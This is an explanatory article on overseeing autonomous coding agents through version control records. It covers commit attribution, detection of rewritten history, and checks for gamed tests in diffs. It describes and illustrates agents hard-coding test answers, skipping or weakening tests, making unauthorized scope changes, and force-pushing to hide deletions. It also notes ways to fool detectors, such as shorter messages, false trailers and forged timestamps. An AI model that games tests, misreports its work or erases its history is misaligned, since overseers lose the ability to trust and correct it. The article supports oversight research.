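# Using version control history to oversee autonomous coding agents

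## What version control records and what an overseer looks for

Version control software records each saved version of a project's files, along with who changed them, when and why. Programmers use it to work on the same code without overwriting one another's changes, and to find out how a particular line came to be there. The most widely used system is Git, an open-source program, and many projects keep their Git records on the hosting service GitHub.

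An autonomous coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and saves its changes over many steps with little human direction. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. These agents submit their work as ordinary version control records, so an overseer (the person or program responsible for checking that work) can search the records for misconduct without having watched the agent. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, counted more than 400,000 proposed changes from Codex alone in public GitHub projects, in under two months after its release in May 2025. One developer submitted 164 agent-written proposals in three days, compared with 176 over three years without an agent. Nobody reads code closely at that rate, so programs have to do much of the searching.

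### The parts of the record

Suppose a project has a function, `parse_date`, that turns text such as "2024-02-29" into a date. It rejects 29 February in leap years because its code gives every February 28 days. A maintainer asks an agent to fix this. The code is in `dates.py`, and a currently failing test checks that the parser accepts 29 February 2024.

After editing the file, the agent makes a commit, a saved snapshot of the whole project. According to Git's glossary, a commit holds the files, an author, a committer (whoever put the change into the repository, not always its author), a date, and its parents. It also has a message describing the change. A commit's parent is the commit that came just before it. The first commit in a project has no parent, and a commit that joins two lines of work has two or more. Following parents backwards gives the project's history.

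Git names each commit by a hash, a string of 40 characters computed from the commit's contents. Altering an old commit produces a different commit with a different hash, so an overseer who noted the original hash will notice a substitution. The hash doesn't show who made the commit, since whoever makes it can type any name into the author field.

A diff is the list of lines added and removed between two states of the project. This is what a correct fix might look like, with a minus sign before the removed line and a plus sign before the added one:

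```diff
--- a/dates.py
+++ b/dates.py
 def days_in_month(year, month):
     if month == 2:
-        return 28
+        return 29 if calendar.isleap(year) else 28
```

Git stores snapshots rather than changes, so it computes a diff on request and can do so between any two commits. The choice of commits affects which changes an overseer sees. If the agent deletes a test in its second commit and restores it in its fourth, a diff from start to finish shows neither change.

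The agent normally works on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version unchanged. It opens a pull request to propose merging its commits into the main branch. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the reviewer sees a page with one tab for the description and discussion, and others for the commits, the automated test results, and the diff.

The merge method determines how much of a branch's history reaches the main branch, and few people choose it with oversight in mind. An ordinary merge keeps every commit from the branch. A squash merge combines them into one, so if the agent took five commits to fix the parser, the main branch receives a single commit with the net result. GitHub's *Pull request merges* recommends squashing for branches with many small fixup commits, and lists the loss of the intermediate commits from the main branch as a drawback. Rebasing keeps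 the commits separate but recreates them under new hashes, which makes them harder to match to anything the overseer logged earlier.

A force push can remove history even before anyone merges. Normally, Git refuses to update a published branch unless the new version builds on the old one. The force option turns that check off, so the server can lose commits. An agent that had published a commit deleting the leap-year test could rewrite its branch without that commit and force push, leaving a branch that looks as if the deletion never happened. Administrators can forbid force pushes by protecting a branch, but GitHub notes that the protected branch is usually the default one, and the agent works on a different branch.

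### Two failures, and honest mistakes

Specification gaming means satisfying the test or metric for a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. In the example, the agent knows which date the test uses:

```diff
--- a/dates.py
+++ b/dates.py
 def parse_date(text):
+    if text == "2024-02-29":
+        return date(2024, 2, 29)
     year, month, day = (int(p) for p in text.split("-"))
```

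The test now passes and the parser is as broken as before. It will reject 29 February 2028.

An unauthorized scope change is an edit or action that the task neither asked for nor needed. Here the agent may have repaired the parser perfectly well, and the trouble is in another file of the same pull request:

```diff
--- a/settings.py
+++ b/settings.py
-SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES = 15
+SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES = 1440
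```

Users now stay logged in for a day instead of 15 minutes, a change the leap-year fix did not require. The definition covers actions as well as edits. An agent that deleted a database while testing its fix would also have gone outside its task, but the deletion would not appear in any diff.

Agents also make mistakes. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes separately from unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things that monitoring should detect. It is not always easy to tell a mistake from gaming. Suppose the agent had written `29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28`. This is the leap-year rule as many people remember it, but it accepts 29 February 2100, a date that will not exist. Like the gamed version, it passes the visible test and would fail a well-chosen held-out test (one the agent never sees). A failed held-out test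 therefore shows that the solution is bad, but not that the agent gamed anything. The code itself is better evidence, because the mistaken version attempts a general rule while the gamed one contains the test's input.

Motive matters less for scope changes. An agent that reformats all of `dates.py` out of habit has made edits the task did not need, and the reviewer still has to read them. If the correct fix requires a new line importing Python's calendar module, that line is within scope even though the maintainer never mentioned it. Some cases are harder to judge, such as when an agent finds the same bug in a second file and fixes it there too.

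### Four layers of evidence

The final diff compares the main branch with the agent's finished work, and in principle it shows what will change if the maintainer merges. The hard-coded date and the longer session timeout are both visible there. It is also the hardest layer for the agent to misreport, because Git computes it from the stored files, whereas the agent writes the commit messages and pull request descriptions itself. But the diff cannot show how the agent arrived at the result, or whether the change is unusual for this project.

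An overseer can use the sequence of commits to see how the agent arrived at its final code. If the agent first wrote a general leap-year rule, saw some other test fail, and then replaced the rule with a hard-coded date, three commits may record those steps, while the final diff shows only the hard-coded date. The history may also lack these steps, because some agents make one large commit at the end, and a squash merge or force push can remove intermediate commits.

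An overseer can compare a pull request with the project's long history, which consists of the commits that everyone has made over the years. Two files co-change when the same commit or pull request modifies both. If `dates.py` and `settings.py` have never co-changed in six years, a pull request that touches both deserves a question. The history can also help an overseer notice a missing change. For example, nearly every past change to the parser may have come with a change to the page documenting its formats, but this one did not. Most of the history predates the agent's session, so the agent has had little chance to shape it. It can show what is customary, but not what the maintainer authorized.

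The trajectory is the full log of the agent's session, kept outside Git. It includes what the agent read, the commands it ran, its edits and, where available, its written reasoning. An overseer could learn only from the trajectory that the database was deleted, or that the agent opened the test file just before it hard-coded the date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, but finds that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Access is a more basic obstacle. Whoever runs the agent can keep the log, but a maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger will usually have only the Git record.

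### Mining repositories, and the AIDev dataset

Researchers were studying version control records long before coding agents existed. Their field, mining software repositories, treats commits, code reviews and bug reports as data and looks for patterns across many projects, such as which files tend to change together. Its main conference met for the 21st time in 2024. Earlier studies looked at bots that, for example, propose updates to the outside packages a project uses, and found that people accepted the bots' pull requests less often than human ones and complained of noise. Those bots followed fixed rules within narrow limits, whereas coding agents choose their own edits, so researchers needed new data to study them.

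*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is the largest collection to come out of this work so far. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 repositories, involving 72,189 developers. For most pull requests, it has only basic facts such as title, description, dates and outcome. A curated subset of 33,596 pull requests, under 4% of the total, adds the commits, diffs, review comments and timeline of events, so a check on diffs can be tested only on this subset. These pull requests come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity).

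Li and colleagues found the pull requests in the first release by searching GitHub for marks that each agent tends to leave. They identified Codex, Copilot and Cursor by branch names beginning with the product's name, Devin by a dedicated bot account, and Claude Code by a line crediting Claude as co-author. The release excludes work without these marks. This may partly explain why 411,621 of its 456,535 pull requests came from Codex and only 1,509 from Claude Code, but the size of the effect can't be determined from the search.

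The mix of agents also changes with the popularity filter. Codex wrote nine in ten of the pull requests in the full first release, but among repositories with more than 500 stars, it wrote 2,686 and Devin wrote 2,729. A result about "agent pull requests" can therefore be mostly about one product or about several, depending on the star cutoff the researcher chose.

A single repository can also dominate the data. For *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) took AIDev's curated subset and kept merged pull requests in its five most common programming languages. One repository supplied 39.3% of the remaining 19,403 pull requests, and the two largest together supplied 57.5%. This spoiled one of their pilot studies, which was meant to compare good code with bad but measured one project's peculiarities because 12 of the 13 pull requests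 in the low-quality group came from that project. For the main study, they allowed at most nine pull requests per repository and ended up with 465 from 246 repositories. Any study that uses AIDev without a similar cap risks the same problem.

AIDev's collection also ended on 1 August 2025, so the dataset has no direct evidence about the far more capable agents of late 2026. The most awkward gap for an overseer is that AIDev does not mark the pull requests in which an agent gamed a test or strayed from its task. It classifies each curated pull request only by purpose (bug fix, new feature, documentation). An overseer can use the dataset to try out a check on realistic changes, but finding the share that are bad would take a good deal more labelling by hand.

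### Measuring a check

That share is the base rate, and it matters a great deal to how useful a check turns out to be. Take 1,000 pull requests of which 20 are bad, meaning gamed or out of scope, and a check that flags some of them. The counts here are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good changes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

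The base rate of bad changes is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The check flags 16 of the 20 bad changes, a true-positive rate (also called recall) of 80%. It also flags 49 of the 980 good changes, a false-positive rate of 5%. Of the 65 flagged changes, 16 are bad, a precision of about 25%. So about three in four flags are false alarms, even though the check catches most bad changes and flags few good ones.

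The reason is that good changes are so much more numerous. Writing *b* for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate:

precision = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*))

The same check has a precision of 94% on a test set in which half the changes are bad. If only one change in 500 is bad, precision falls to 3%, or about 31 false alarms for each bad change it finds. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate of bad changes in the sample. The true-positive and false-positive rates carry over better between settings, provided the changes in the new setting resemble those in the test.

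## Establishing which commits an agent made and whether the history is complete

Before checking an agent's work, an overseer has to work out which commits the agent made and whether any of them are missing from the history. The author field alone is not enough to identify the agent's commits, but most coding agents leave other marks, and overseers usually start by searching for those.

### The marks that agents leave

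Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, compiled search rules for these marks by reading the agents' documentation and examining repositories that use them. The rules cover more than 50 agents. When the same group applied them to 128,018 GitHub projects, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026. The main kinds of mark are these:

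| Mark | Example | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author trailer | `Co-authored-by: Claude` | A user turns it off, or tells the agent not to sign |
| Bot account | `devin-ai-integration[bot]` | The agent runs on a developer's machine and commits under the developer's name |
| Message signature | "Generated with Claude Code" | A user turns it off, or a squash merge drops the original message |
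| Branch prefix | `codex/` or `copilot/` | A user changes the prefix |
| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` or `.cursor/` | Developers keep the file out of the repository |

A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message that pairs a label with a value, such as a co-author's name and email address.

The overseer can first compare the commit's author and committer with a list of known agent accounts, then search the message for trailers and signatures, ignoring capitalisation because agents vary it. If that finds nothing, the pull request that carried the commit may still have a recognisable branch name or label. Git does not store branch names in commits, so this evidence has to come from the hosting service. A configuration file is the weakest evidence because it shows that somebody set up an agent in the project but does not connect the agent to any particular commit.

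All of these marks are optional. Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Agent or Human?*). The code editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases, so a fall in marked commits may reflect a new default rather than less use of the agent. Robbes and colleagues also found projects whose written instructions tell the agent never to sign a commit. More than 40% of the projects with some mark of agent use had no such marks in their commits. About 20% of projects with agent configuration or instruction files excluded all of them through `.gitignore`, which lists files for Git to ignore.

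The number of agent commits a search finds depends heavily on which marks it looks for. In the largest count so far, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched the October 2025 snapshot of World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories. It found 28,154 commits whose author used Claude's own email address. Including trailers and message signatures raised the total to 850,157, so the email search alone had found 3.3% of the detectable commits. The larger number is still a minimum because it leaves out commits with no mark.

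False matches are a much smaller problem. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, every bot-account match was correct. In the April 2026 snapshot, 90.5% of message-signature matches and 92.0% of configuration-file matches were correct. Matching on author names was a little less accurate, partly because some human programmers are named Claude. An overseer can therefore usually trust a mark, but should record an unmarked commit as "unknown", not "human".

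Whether a search covers commits or pull requests also affects which agents it finds. The AIDev dataset has 814,522 pull requests from Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code. Khosravani and Mockus, who searched commits, found 843 from Codex and 850,157 from Claude Code. They say this is because Codex's changes usually arrive through squash merges that drop the agent's name, while Claude Code signs commits directly. During the period AIDev covers, searching only pull requests would have missed 79% of the repositories whose commits showed Claude Code in use.

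### A project in which agents made every commit

Researchers can rarely measure how many agent commits go unmarked, because they rarely know how many commits agents made in total. One exception is the mathematics project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of one of the main components of MIP\* = RE, a theorem about how much a questioner can verify by interrogating two powerful provers that share quantum entanglement. People set the goals and audited the results, but language-model sessions produced all 126,367 lines of the proof and all 2,778 commits.

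The Git record looks very different, with a human account named as the author of 2,314 commits, or 83.3%. Dedicated agent accounts made the other 464, and 324 of the commits under human names credit an agent as co-author. An overseer who searched only for agent accounts would find 16.7% of the commits, and including co-author credits in the search would raise the total to 788, or 28.4%.

Early in the project, the researchers ran agents in terminals on their own computers, and the agents committed under the Git credentials already stored there. No one was trying to hide the agents' work, but the team set up separate agent identities and trailers only later. Agents also posted 782 replies to line-by-line code review comments under developers' accounts, so those replies were not evidence that a person had looked at the code.

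The 28.4% figure comes from one unusual project, so it is not an estimate for software in general. Still, seven in ten commits carried no mark, even though the project was carefully documented and its members had no reason to conceal their agents.

### Recognising an agent by its style

When a commit has no mark identifying the agent that made it, an overseer can look for habits of style. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from AIDev to tell which of five agents had written each one. It used 41 features, including the length of commit messages, the number of files changed and the density of code comments. The most useful feature by far was the share of commit messages that ran over several lines. The classifier reached an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 97.2%.

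This score is an average weighted by the number of pull requests, and Codex wrote 65% of them. The F1 was 99% for Codex but 67% for Claude Code, because the classifier missed 43% of Claude Code's pull requests and attributed most of those to Devin. Weighting the five agents equally would give an F1 of about 89%. A more basic limitation is that the training data contained no human work, so the classifier could only attribute a person's change to one of the five agents.

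A follow-up study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), added 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human and removed agents' names, trailers, links and templates from the text. It still identified the agent with a weighted F1 of 0.96, but separated agents from humans less well, with an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample. Nearly all of the useful information came from descriptions and commit messages, and the code added almost nothing.

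Telling five known agents apart is easier than telling agents from humans. Each agent is roughly like a single author with fixed defaults, so the classifier only has to find the closest match. The human category covers thousands of people with different habits, some of whom write much as an agent does. It also includes some agent work, since Ghaleb found that at least 5% of AIDev's "human" pull requests disclose an agent in their own text. Agent commits are also rare in most projects, which a balanced test sample doesn't reflect.

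Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on the harder task in October 2026 under more realistic conditions. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, identified agent commits by their marks, and then deleted the marks. They left out Codex because they could not recognise its commits. The test repositories were absent from the training data, and agents had made 5.9% of their commits. One detector used up to 39 features describing the message, the types of file, the size of the change, and the style and vocabulary of the added code. Another, which performed better, used word frequencies in the message and the diff.

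The better detector had an AUC of 0.859, which means it would score a random agent commit higher than a random human commit about 86% of the time. In a set of 1,000 commits, about 59 would be from agents. At the threshold the researchers chose, the detector would flag about 88 commits, but only 29 of these would be from agents, and it would miss the other 30 agent commits. That is a precision of 33%, although the real figure is uncertain because some of the "human" commits may be unmarked agent work.

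The detectors relied mostly on length. In the typical repository, the median commit message had 73 words when Claude Code wrote it and 10 when a human did. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the feature-based detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, where 0.5 is chance. This is a serious weakness for oversight, since anyone can tell an agent to write shorter messages. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a more capable model, did only about as well as the trained detectors on the same sample when given 16 labelled examples.

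The detectors performed worse on agents missing from their training data. When trained only on other agents, the word-based detector had an AUC of 0.524 for Claude Code, and the feature-based detector had an AUC of 0.702. But with a threshold chosen on those other agents, the feature-based detector identified only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

Detection performance also varied over time. Without retraining, a detector trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot that July, 0.61 in May 2026, and 0.78 in August 2026. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that the dip came from a temporary fall in the share of Copilot messages containing its standard workflow lines. For Claude Code, the same detector with a fixed threshold caught at most 9.1% of commits in any later month. Retraining on data through July 2026 helped with Claude Code but not clearly with Copilot. An overseer could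 use the detector's score to choose which unmarked commits to examine first, but not to decide who wrote them.

### Finding history that someone has rewritten

A complete set of author labels is little help if some commits are missing from the history. An agent can use `git commit --amend` to replace its latest commit, or a rebase to reorder, combine or drop several. Either command removes the original commits from the branch's history, but doesn't destroy them immediately.

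If an agent rewrites its commits before it first pushes the branch, the server never receives the originals, which could then be found only on the agent's machine or in its session log. If the agent has already pushed the branch, it needs a force push to replace the published version, and the server can log that.

A useful log entry gives the branch and its latest commit before and after the push. In an ordinary push, the new commit descends from the old one. If it does not, someone has rewritten the branch. The command `git merge-base --is-ancestor` checks whether one commit descends from another, as long as the overseer has copies of both.

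Mockus (2026), in *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, searched for rewrites across public GitHub using GHArchive, a public log of activity on the site. The log has no field marking force pushes, so Mockus compared each push with the previous one. For example, the log might record three pushes to a branch: from nothing to A, from A to B, and from A to C. The last push starts from A even though the branch had already reached B, so Mockus infers that a force push discarded B. This method produced a dataset of 166,710,831 force-push events in 19.9 million repositories. Of the 1.1 billion commits in the push log, Mockus classified 6.5% as rewritten and absent from World of Code.

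The count may be too high. Missing hours in GHArchive can break the sequence in the same way, as Mockus acknowledges. The method also depends on what GitHub records as the starting point of a push. Git's own server scripts receive the branch's actual latest commit as the starting point, which would make the last push in the example B to C, with no break. If GitHub's events do the same, many of the 166.7 million events counted may be gaps in the log rather than force pushes. The ancestry test avoids this problem because it depends on how the commits are related.

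Taken at face value, the data show force pushes in about a quarter of the 78 million repositories studied. Developers often use them to tidy a branch before review, so a force push alone is weak evidence of misconduct. The overseer needs to recover the discarded commits and compare them with their replacements. Some losses, including those from deleting a branch or making a repository private, do not appear in a push sequence.

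### Recovering replaced commits: a student project

Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) carried out such a recovery in *Is This Code Mine?* while auditing 18 applications that pairs of students built with coding agents. The assignment required students to commit a dated specification for each part of the application before its code, and it forbade rewriting history. The researchers queried GitHub's activity record, which lists force pushes and when branches were created or deleted, so they did not have to infer rewrites from gaps.

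For one project, the record showed that on 6 October 2026 somebody had created a backup branch with a Portuguese name meaning "main before specs", made two force pushes, and deleted the backup. GitHub still held the replaced commits, and the researchers retrieved them through its API. The original history had 39 commits and no specifications. The version the students submitted had 75 commits, 22 of which added specifications. Three of those 22 commits were dated before the repository existed. In the recorded session, a student had asked the agent for specifications that appeared to date from the project's first day.

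The researchers also looked for invented times. Git lets a user set a commit's date and time by hand, and people who make up a time tend to choose a whole minute. About one in 60 genuine timestamps should have zero seconds, so the expected number among 22 commits is less than one. This project had 13, and the probability of that happening by chance is less than 1 in 10^17. Three other projects had some specification commits with zero seconds, but not enough to be suspicious. The test is easy to evade, since a forger could choose the seconds at random. It is best used alongside the server's record, which the students could not edit through Git.

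### Settings that preserve the record

The simplest precaution is to give the agent its own account and Git credentials before its first session. The MIP\* = RE team did this only partway through. The commits should also name the person who started the session. In one of the student projects that Pinto and colleagues audited, Codex authored all ten commits, and nothing in the repository showed which student had directed it.

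A rule requiring trailers also needs enforcement. Students in the course were told to put two trailers on every commit, one naming the agent and one naming the specification. In the median project 69% of commits had both, and in three projects none did. Horikawa and colleagues recommend checking for a trailer in continuous integration, the automated checks that run on each proposed change. The check prevents careless omissions, but an agent could still write a false trailer.

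They also recommend that agent builders put attribution in signed metadata, which is harder to alter than a line in a commit message. A signature shows which key signed a commit, but not who used it. An agent with access to a developer's key could sign as the developer, so the agent and the developer need separate keys.

Administrators should block force pushes and deletions on the branches where agents work, as well as the main branch. An agent that needs to tidy its commits can publish the new version on a second branch. Ordinary merges preserve more history than squash merges, but a project that prefers to squash can keep the original branch and copy the agent's trailer into the combined commit.

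Even so, someone with enough access can change these settings. Pinto and colleagues therefore argue for a source of truth outside the repository, such as the hosting service's activity log. An overseer can go further and, after each push, copy every agent branch to a second server that never deletes commits and that the agent cannot write to. World of Code also keeps every commit it has collected, even if the project later discards it. However, it collects commits only periodically, so it can miss one that exists briefly, which a copy made at every push would catch.

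## Checking a diff for signs that tests were gamed

Passing tests are usually an agent's main evidence that it has finished a task, and most agents can edit the tests as freely as any other file. An overseer with the agent's full diff can therefore start by looking for interference with the tests and for code that works only for the tested cases. Researchers often call this kind of specification gaming "reward hacking", because a passing test can serve as the reward when a developer trains a coding model.

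### Signs to look for

A sign is specific if honest changes rarely show it. The table lists the signs roughly from most to least specific. An assertion is a line in a test that states what must be true for the test to pass.

| Sign | What the diff shows | Possible honest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a protected test or grading file | A change to a file that the maintainer told the agent to leave alone | The test was wrong |
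| Deleted or skipped test | A test disappears, or gains a marker such as `skip` or `xfail` ("expected to fail") | The feature it covered no longer exists |
| Weakened assertion | An exact comparison becomes a looser one | The intended behaviour changed |
| Expected value in the code | An answer from the test file appears in the program | The value is a real constant |
| Special case for a test input | A branch applies only to the input in the test | The input is a genuine edge case |
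| Changed build or test configuration | A setting alters which tests run, or how failures count | The project is upgrading its tools |

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists similar evidence, including changes to golden files, which store the output a program should produce. Another sign, from *TestJack* (2026), is code that detects when a test is running. For example, a Python program could check for `PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST`, a variable that the testing tool pytest sets during each test, and behave differently when it is present.

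A change to the test configuration is weak evidence of gaming, because projects make such changes for many ordinary reasons and most are innocent. But it can be a sign of something serious, since one setting can disable every test. *TestJack* rates confirmed tampering with the test machinery as critical, a higher severity than it gives hard-coded answers.

The kind of edit matters more than the file it touches. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, treats weakening an existing test as gaming. It treats a patch's overlap with the tests used for grading only as a reason to look closer, because the agent has usually added a legitimate test.

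### Three examples

These examples return to the parser that rejects 29 February. In the first, the agent skips the failing test:

```diff
--- a/tests/test_dates.py
+++ b/tests/test_dates.py
+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")
 def test_leap_day():
     assert parse_date("2024-02-29") == date(2024, 2, 29)
```

A rule can search the added lines of test files for skip markers, and the removed lines for tests that do not reappear under another name or in another file. Comparing which tests ran before and after the change is safer because it also reveals a configuration setting that drops some of them. An AI judge, a language model that reads the change and classifies it, can also check the excuse that the test was "flaky". A flaky test fails at random, but this one failed every time, and it is the test the maintainer wanted to pass.

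In the second example, the agent keeps the test but asks less of the parser:

```diff
 def test_leap_day():
-    assert parse_date("2024-02-29") == date(2024, 2, 29)
+    assert parse_date("2024-02-29") is not None
```

The new assertion would accept any date, including 1 March. A rule that counts assertions misses this because the test has one both before and after the change. A rule that flags every removed or rewritten assertion catches it, but also flags many legitimate updates. The judge has an advantage because it can compare the two lines and recognize that the second is weaker.

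The third example leaves the tests alone and special-cases the year:

```diff
--- a/dates.py
+++ b/dates.py
 def days_in_month(year, month):
     if month == 2:
-        return 28
+        return 29 if year == 2024 else 28
```

Suppose a test checks that February 2024 has 29 days, and an agent passes it by hard-coding the year. A rule that searches the new code for values from the test file would find 2024. But the correct fix also contains 29, so the rule has to ignore common numbers or it will flag honest work. It would still miss `year > 2023`, which also passes the test. A judge can catch both hacks if it knows how leap years work.

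A diff can match a known trick without the tests having been gamed, because the suspicious code might never run or the solution might be correct without it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) therefore counts a submission as gamed only if it contains a known trick, passes the ordinary tests and fails a stricter set. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) instead counts any edit to the test files, even when the agent's answer is correct. The narrower definition is better for finding out whether the code is bad, and the broader one for finding out whether the agent followed a rule against changing tests.

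### Benchmarks for gamed tests

To measure a detector, researchers need changes they already know to be gamed or honest. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) relied on human review to identify them. The researchers took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. For each problem, they gave the agent a folder containing the problem, a solution file, a test script and the test cases, all of which it could edit. They secretly held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. They then checked by hand the solutions their detectors had flagged.

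Gaming was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of its solutions, Claude Code in 2.1%, and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, in none. The other nine problems had tests that contradicted the description or rejected valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers to four of those, Claude Code to three, and Gemini CLI to two.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was flawed. An agent can pass only by breaking those instructions, so every pass counts as gaming and nobody has to judge individual cases. Some tasks came from LiveCodeBench and others from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from open-source Python projects.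 With one altered answer per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 76% of the SWE-bench tasks.

GPT-5 is now well out of date, but newer models still game tests. In November 2026, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks on Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). *CheatBench* (2026), which covers mathematics and office work as well as coding, also reports that current frontier agents are highly prone to cheating.

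The rates on impossible tasks do not carry over to ordinary projects, where most tests are correct. Gabor and colleagues also point out that a developer may want the agent to fix a test that is wrong. Their figures of 0% to 2.1% on correct tests are a better guide to how often agents game tests in everyday work, although they come from contest problems, which are much smaller than most real tasks.

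### What simple rules catch

The simplest rule flags any edit to a test file. In EvilGenie, this rule flagged six solutions, all from Gemini CLI. In five, the agent had deleted the tests after passing them, apparently to tidy up, and the reviewers did not count this as gaming. In the sixth, the agent had rewritten the test script and removed the time limit, which the reviewers did count as gaming, although the solution was also correct under the original script. The rule caught none of the hard-coded answers.

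The usefulness of checking a diff depends on how the agent tends to game tests. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues found that when the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder gamed the tests, they did so by changing them in more than 79% of cases. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, which also included special-casing test inputs and counting calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once built an object that compares as equal to any text, which let a single error code match two different expected values.

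A rule that flags test edits would have missed all 55 gamed solutions that Ghosh collected from the Claude 5.5 models. Every one special-cased the failing test, and none left an edited test behind, even though the set-up allowed test edits. These were small contest tasks, and agents may still edit tests in larger projects, but an overseer cannot rely on test edits to reveal gaming.

A rule that searched the new code for values from the tests did better. It caught 20 of the 44 gamed solutions that Ghosh had set aside to test it, and flagged none of 202 honest ones. It missed special cases built on trivial values such as zero, and formulas that the agent had fitted to the test data.

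### What AI judges catch

The LLM judge in EvilGenie read the problem and the agent's final solution, which is close to reading a diff. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known gaming, and the older GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. When the nine problems with faulty tests are included, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 gamed solutions and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296. Both misses involved an incorrect test case, and because the judge had not seen the tests, the odd code looked like an honest error. An overseer should therefore give the judge the tests along with the change.

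These scores probably overstate how well the judge performs. The reviewers examined 27 suspicious solutions and only spot-checked the rest, so gaming that every detector missed would not lower its scores. There were also only 12 gamed solutions, too few to rank the better judges.

Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read session logs and judge whether tests had been gamed. The judges caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve larger projects. In one missed case, the task was to replace an outdated setting, `db`, with a newer one, `database`. The altered test required `db` to take precedence when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct order. After the test failed, it swapped the two names and cited backward compatibility, and the judge accepted this explanation. The final code has two plausible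 names in the wrong order but no test value or odd branch.

Newer models may be better judges. Ghosh's judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 gamed solutions and flagged 5 of the 202 honest ones. However, it had the full session record, and it did equally well with only the agent's final report, in which the agent had admitted the special case every time. The result does not show how well the judge would do with only a diff.

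Judges also detect some kinds of gaming more easily than others. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on TRACE, a dataset covering 54 kinds of gaming. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote synthetic session logs, some gamed and some honest, and was told to make the gaming subtle. After three software engineers reviewed the logs, 517 remained, 249 of them honest.

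The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read logs one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. These scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for gamed and honest logs, not the share of gaming caught. When Claude Opus 4.5 read logs one at a time, every log it flagged was gamed, but it missed many others. Its score rose by 34 points when it read ten together. Judges did better when more of the logs in a group were honest, which is encouraging because most real changes are honest. An overseer can therefore show the judge several changes at once.

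The judges were fairly good at naming the type of gaming when it involved modified tests or targeted test cases, scoring roughly 0.6 to 0.95. For types that depend more on context, such as misusing tools or leaked information, scores fell to between 0 and 0.4. The judges also tended to excuse gaming when the user in the log had accepted the work or the agent had been open about what it did. One precaution is to have the judge assess the code before it sees anyone's explanation. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so its scores are probably too low for today's judges, but tampering with tests will probably remain one of the easier kinds to spot.

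### How often honest changes edit tests

Agents often edit tests for good reasons, so any alarm for gamed tests has to allow for legitimate edits. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) studied 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. In that sample, 23% of agent commits added or changed a test file, compared with 13% of other commits. The study identified test files by their paths, such as file names beginning with `test_` or folder names containing "test". An overseer who copies this method should check the matches, since a folder called `latest` would also match.

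The study mainly examined mocks, which stand in for a real component, such as a database, during a test. Among commits that touched tests, agents' commits added mocks 36% of the time, compared with 26% for other commits. Mocks are normal practice, but a test can use so many that it no longer tests the real code. A reviewer might glance at them, but they are far too common to justify an alarm.

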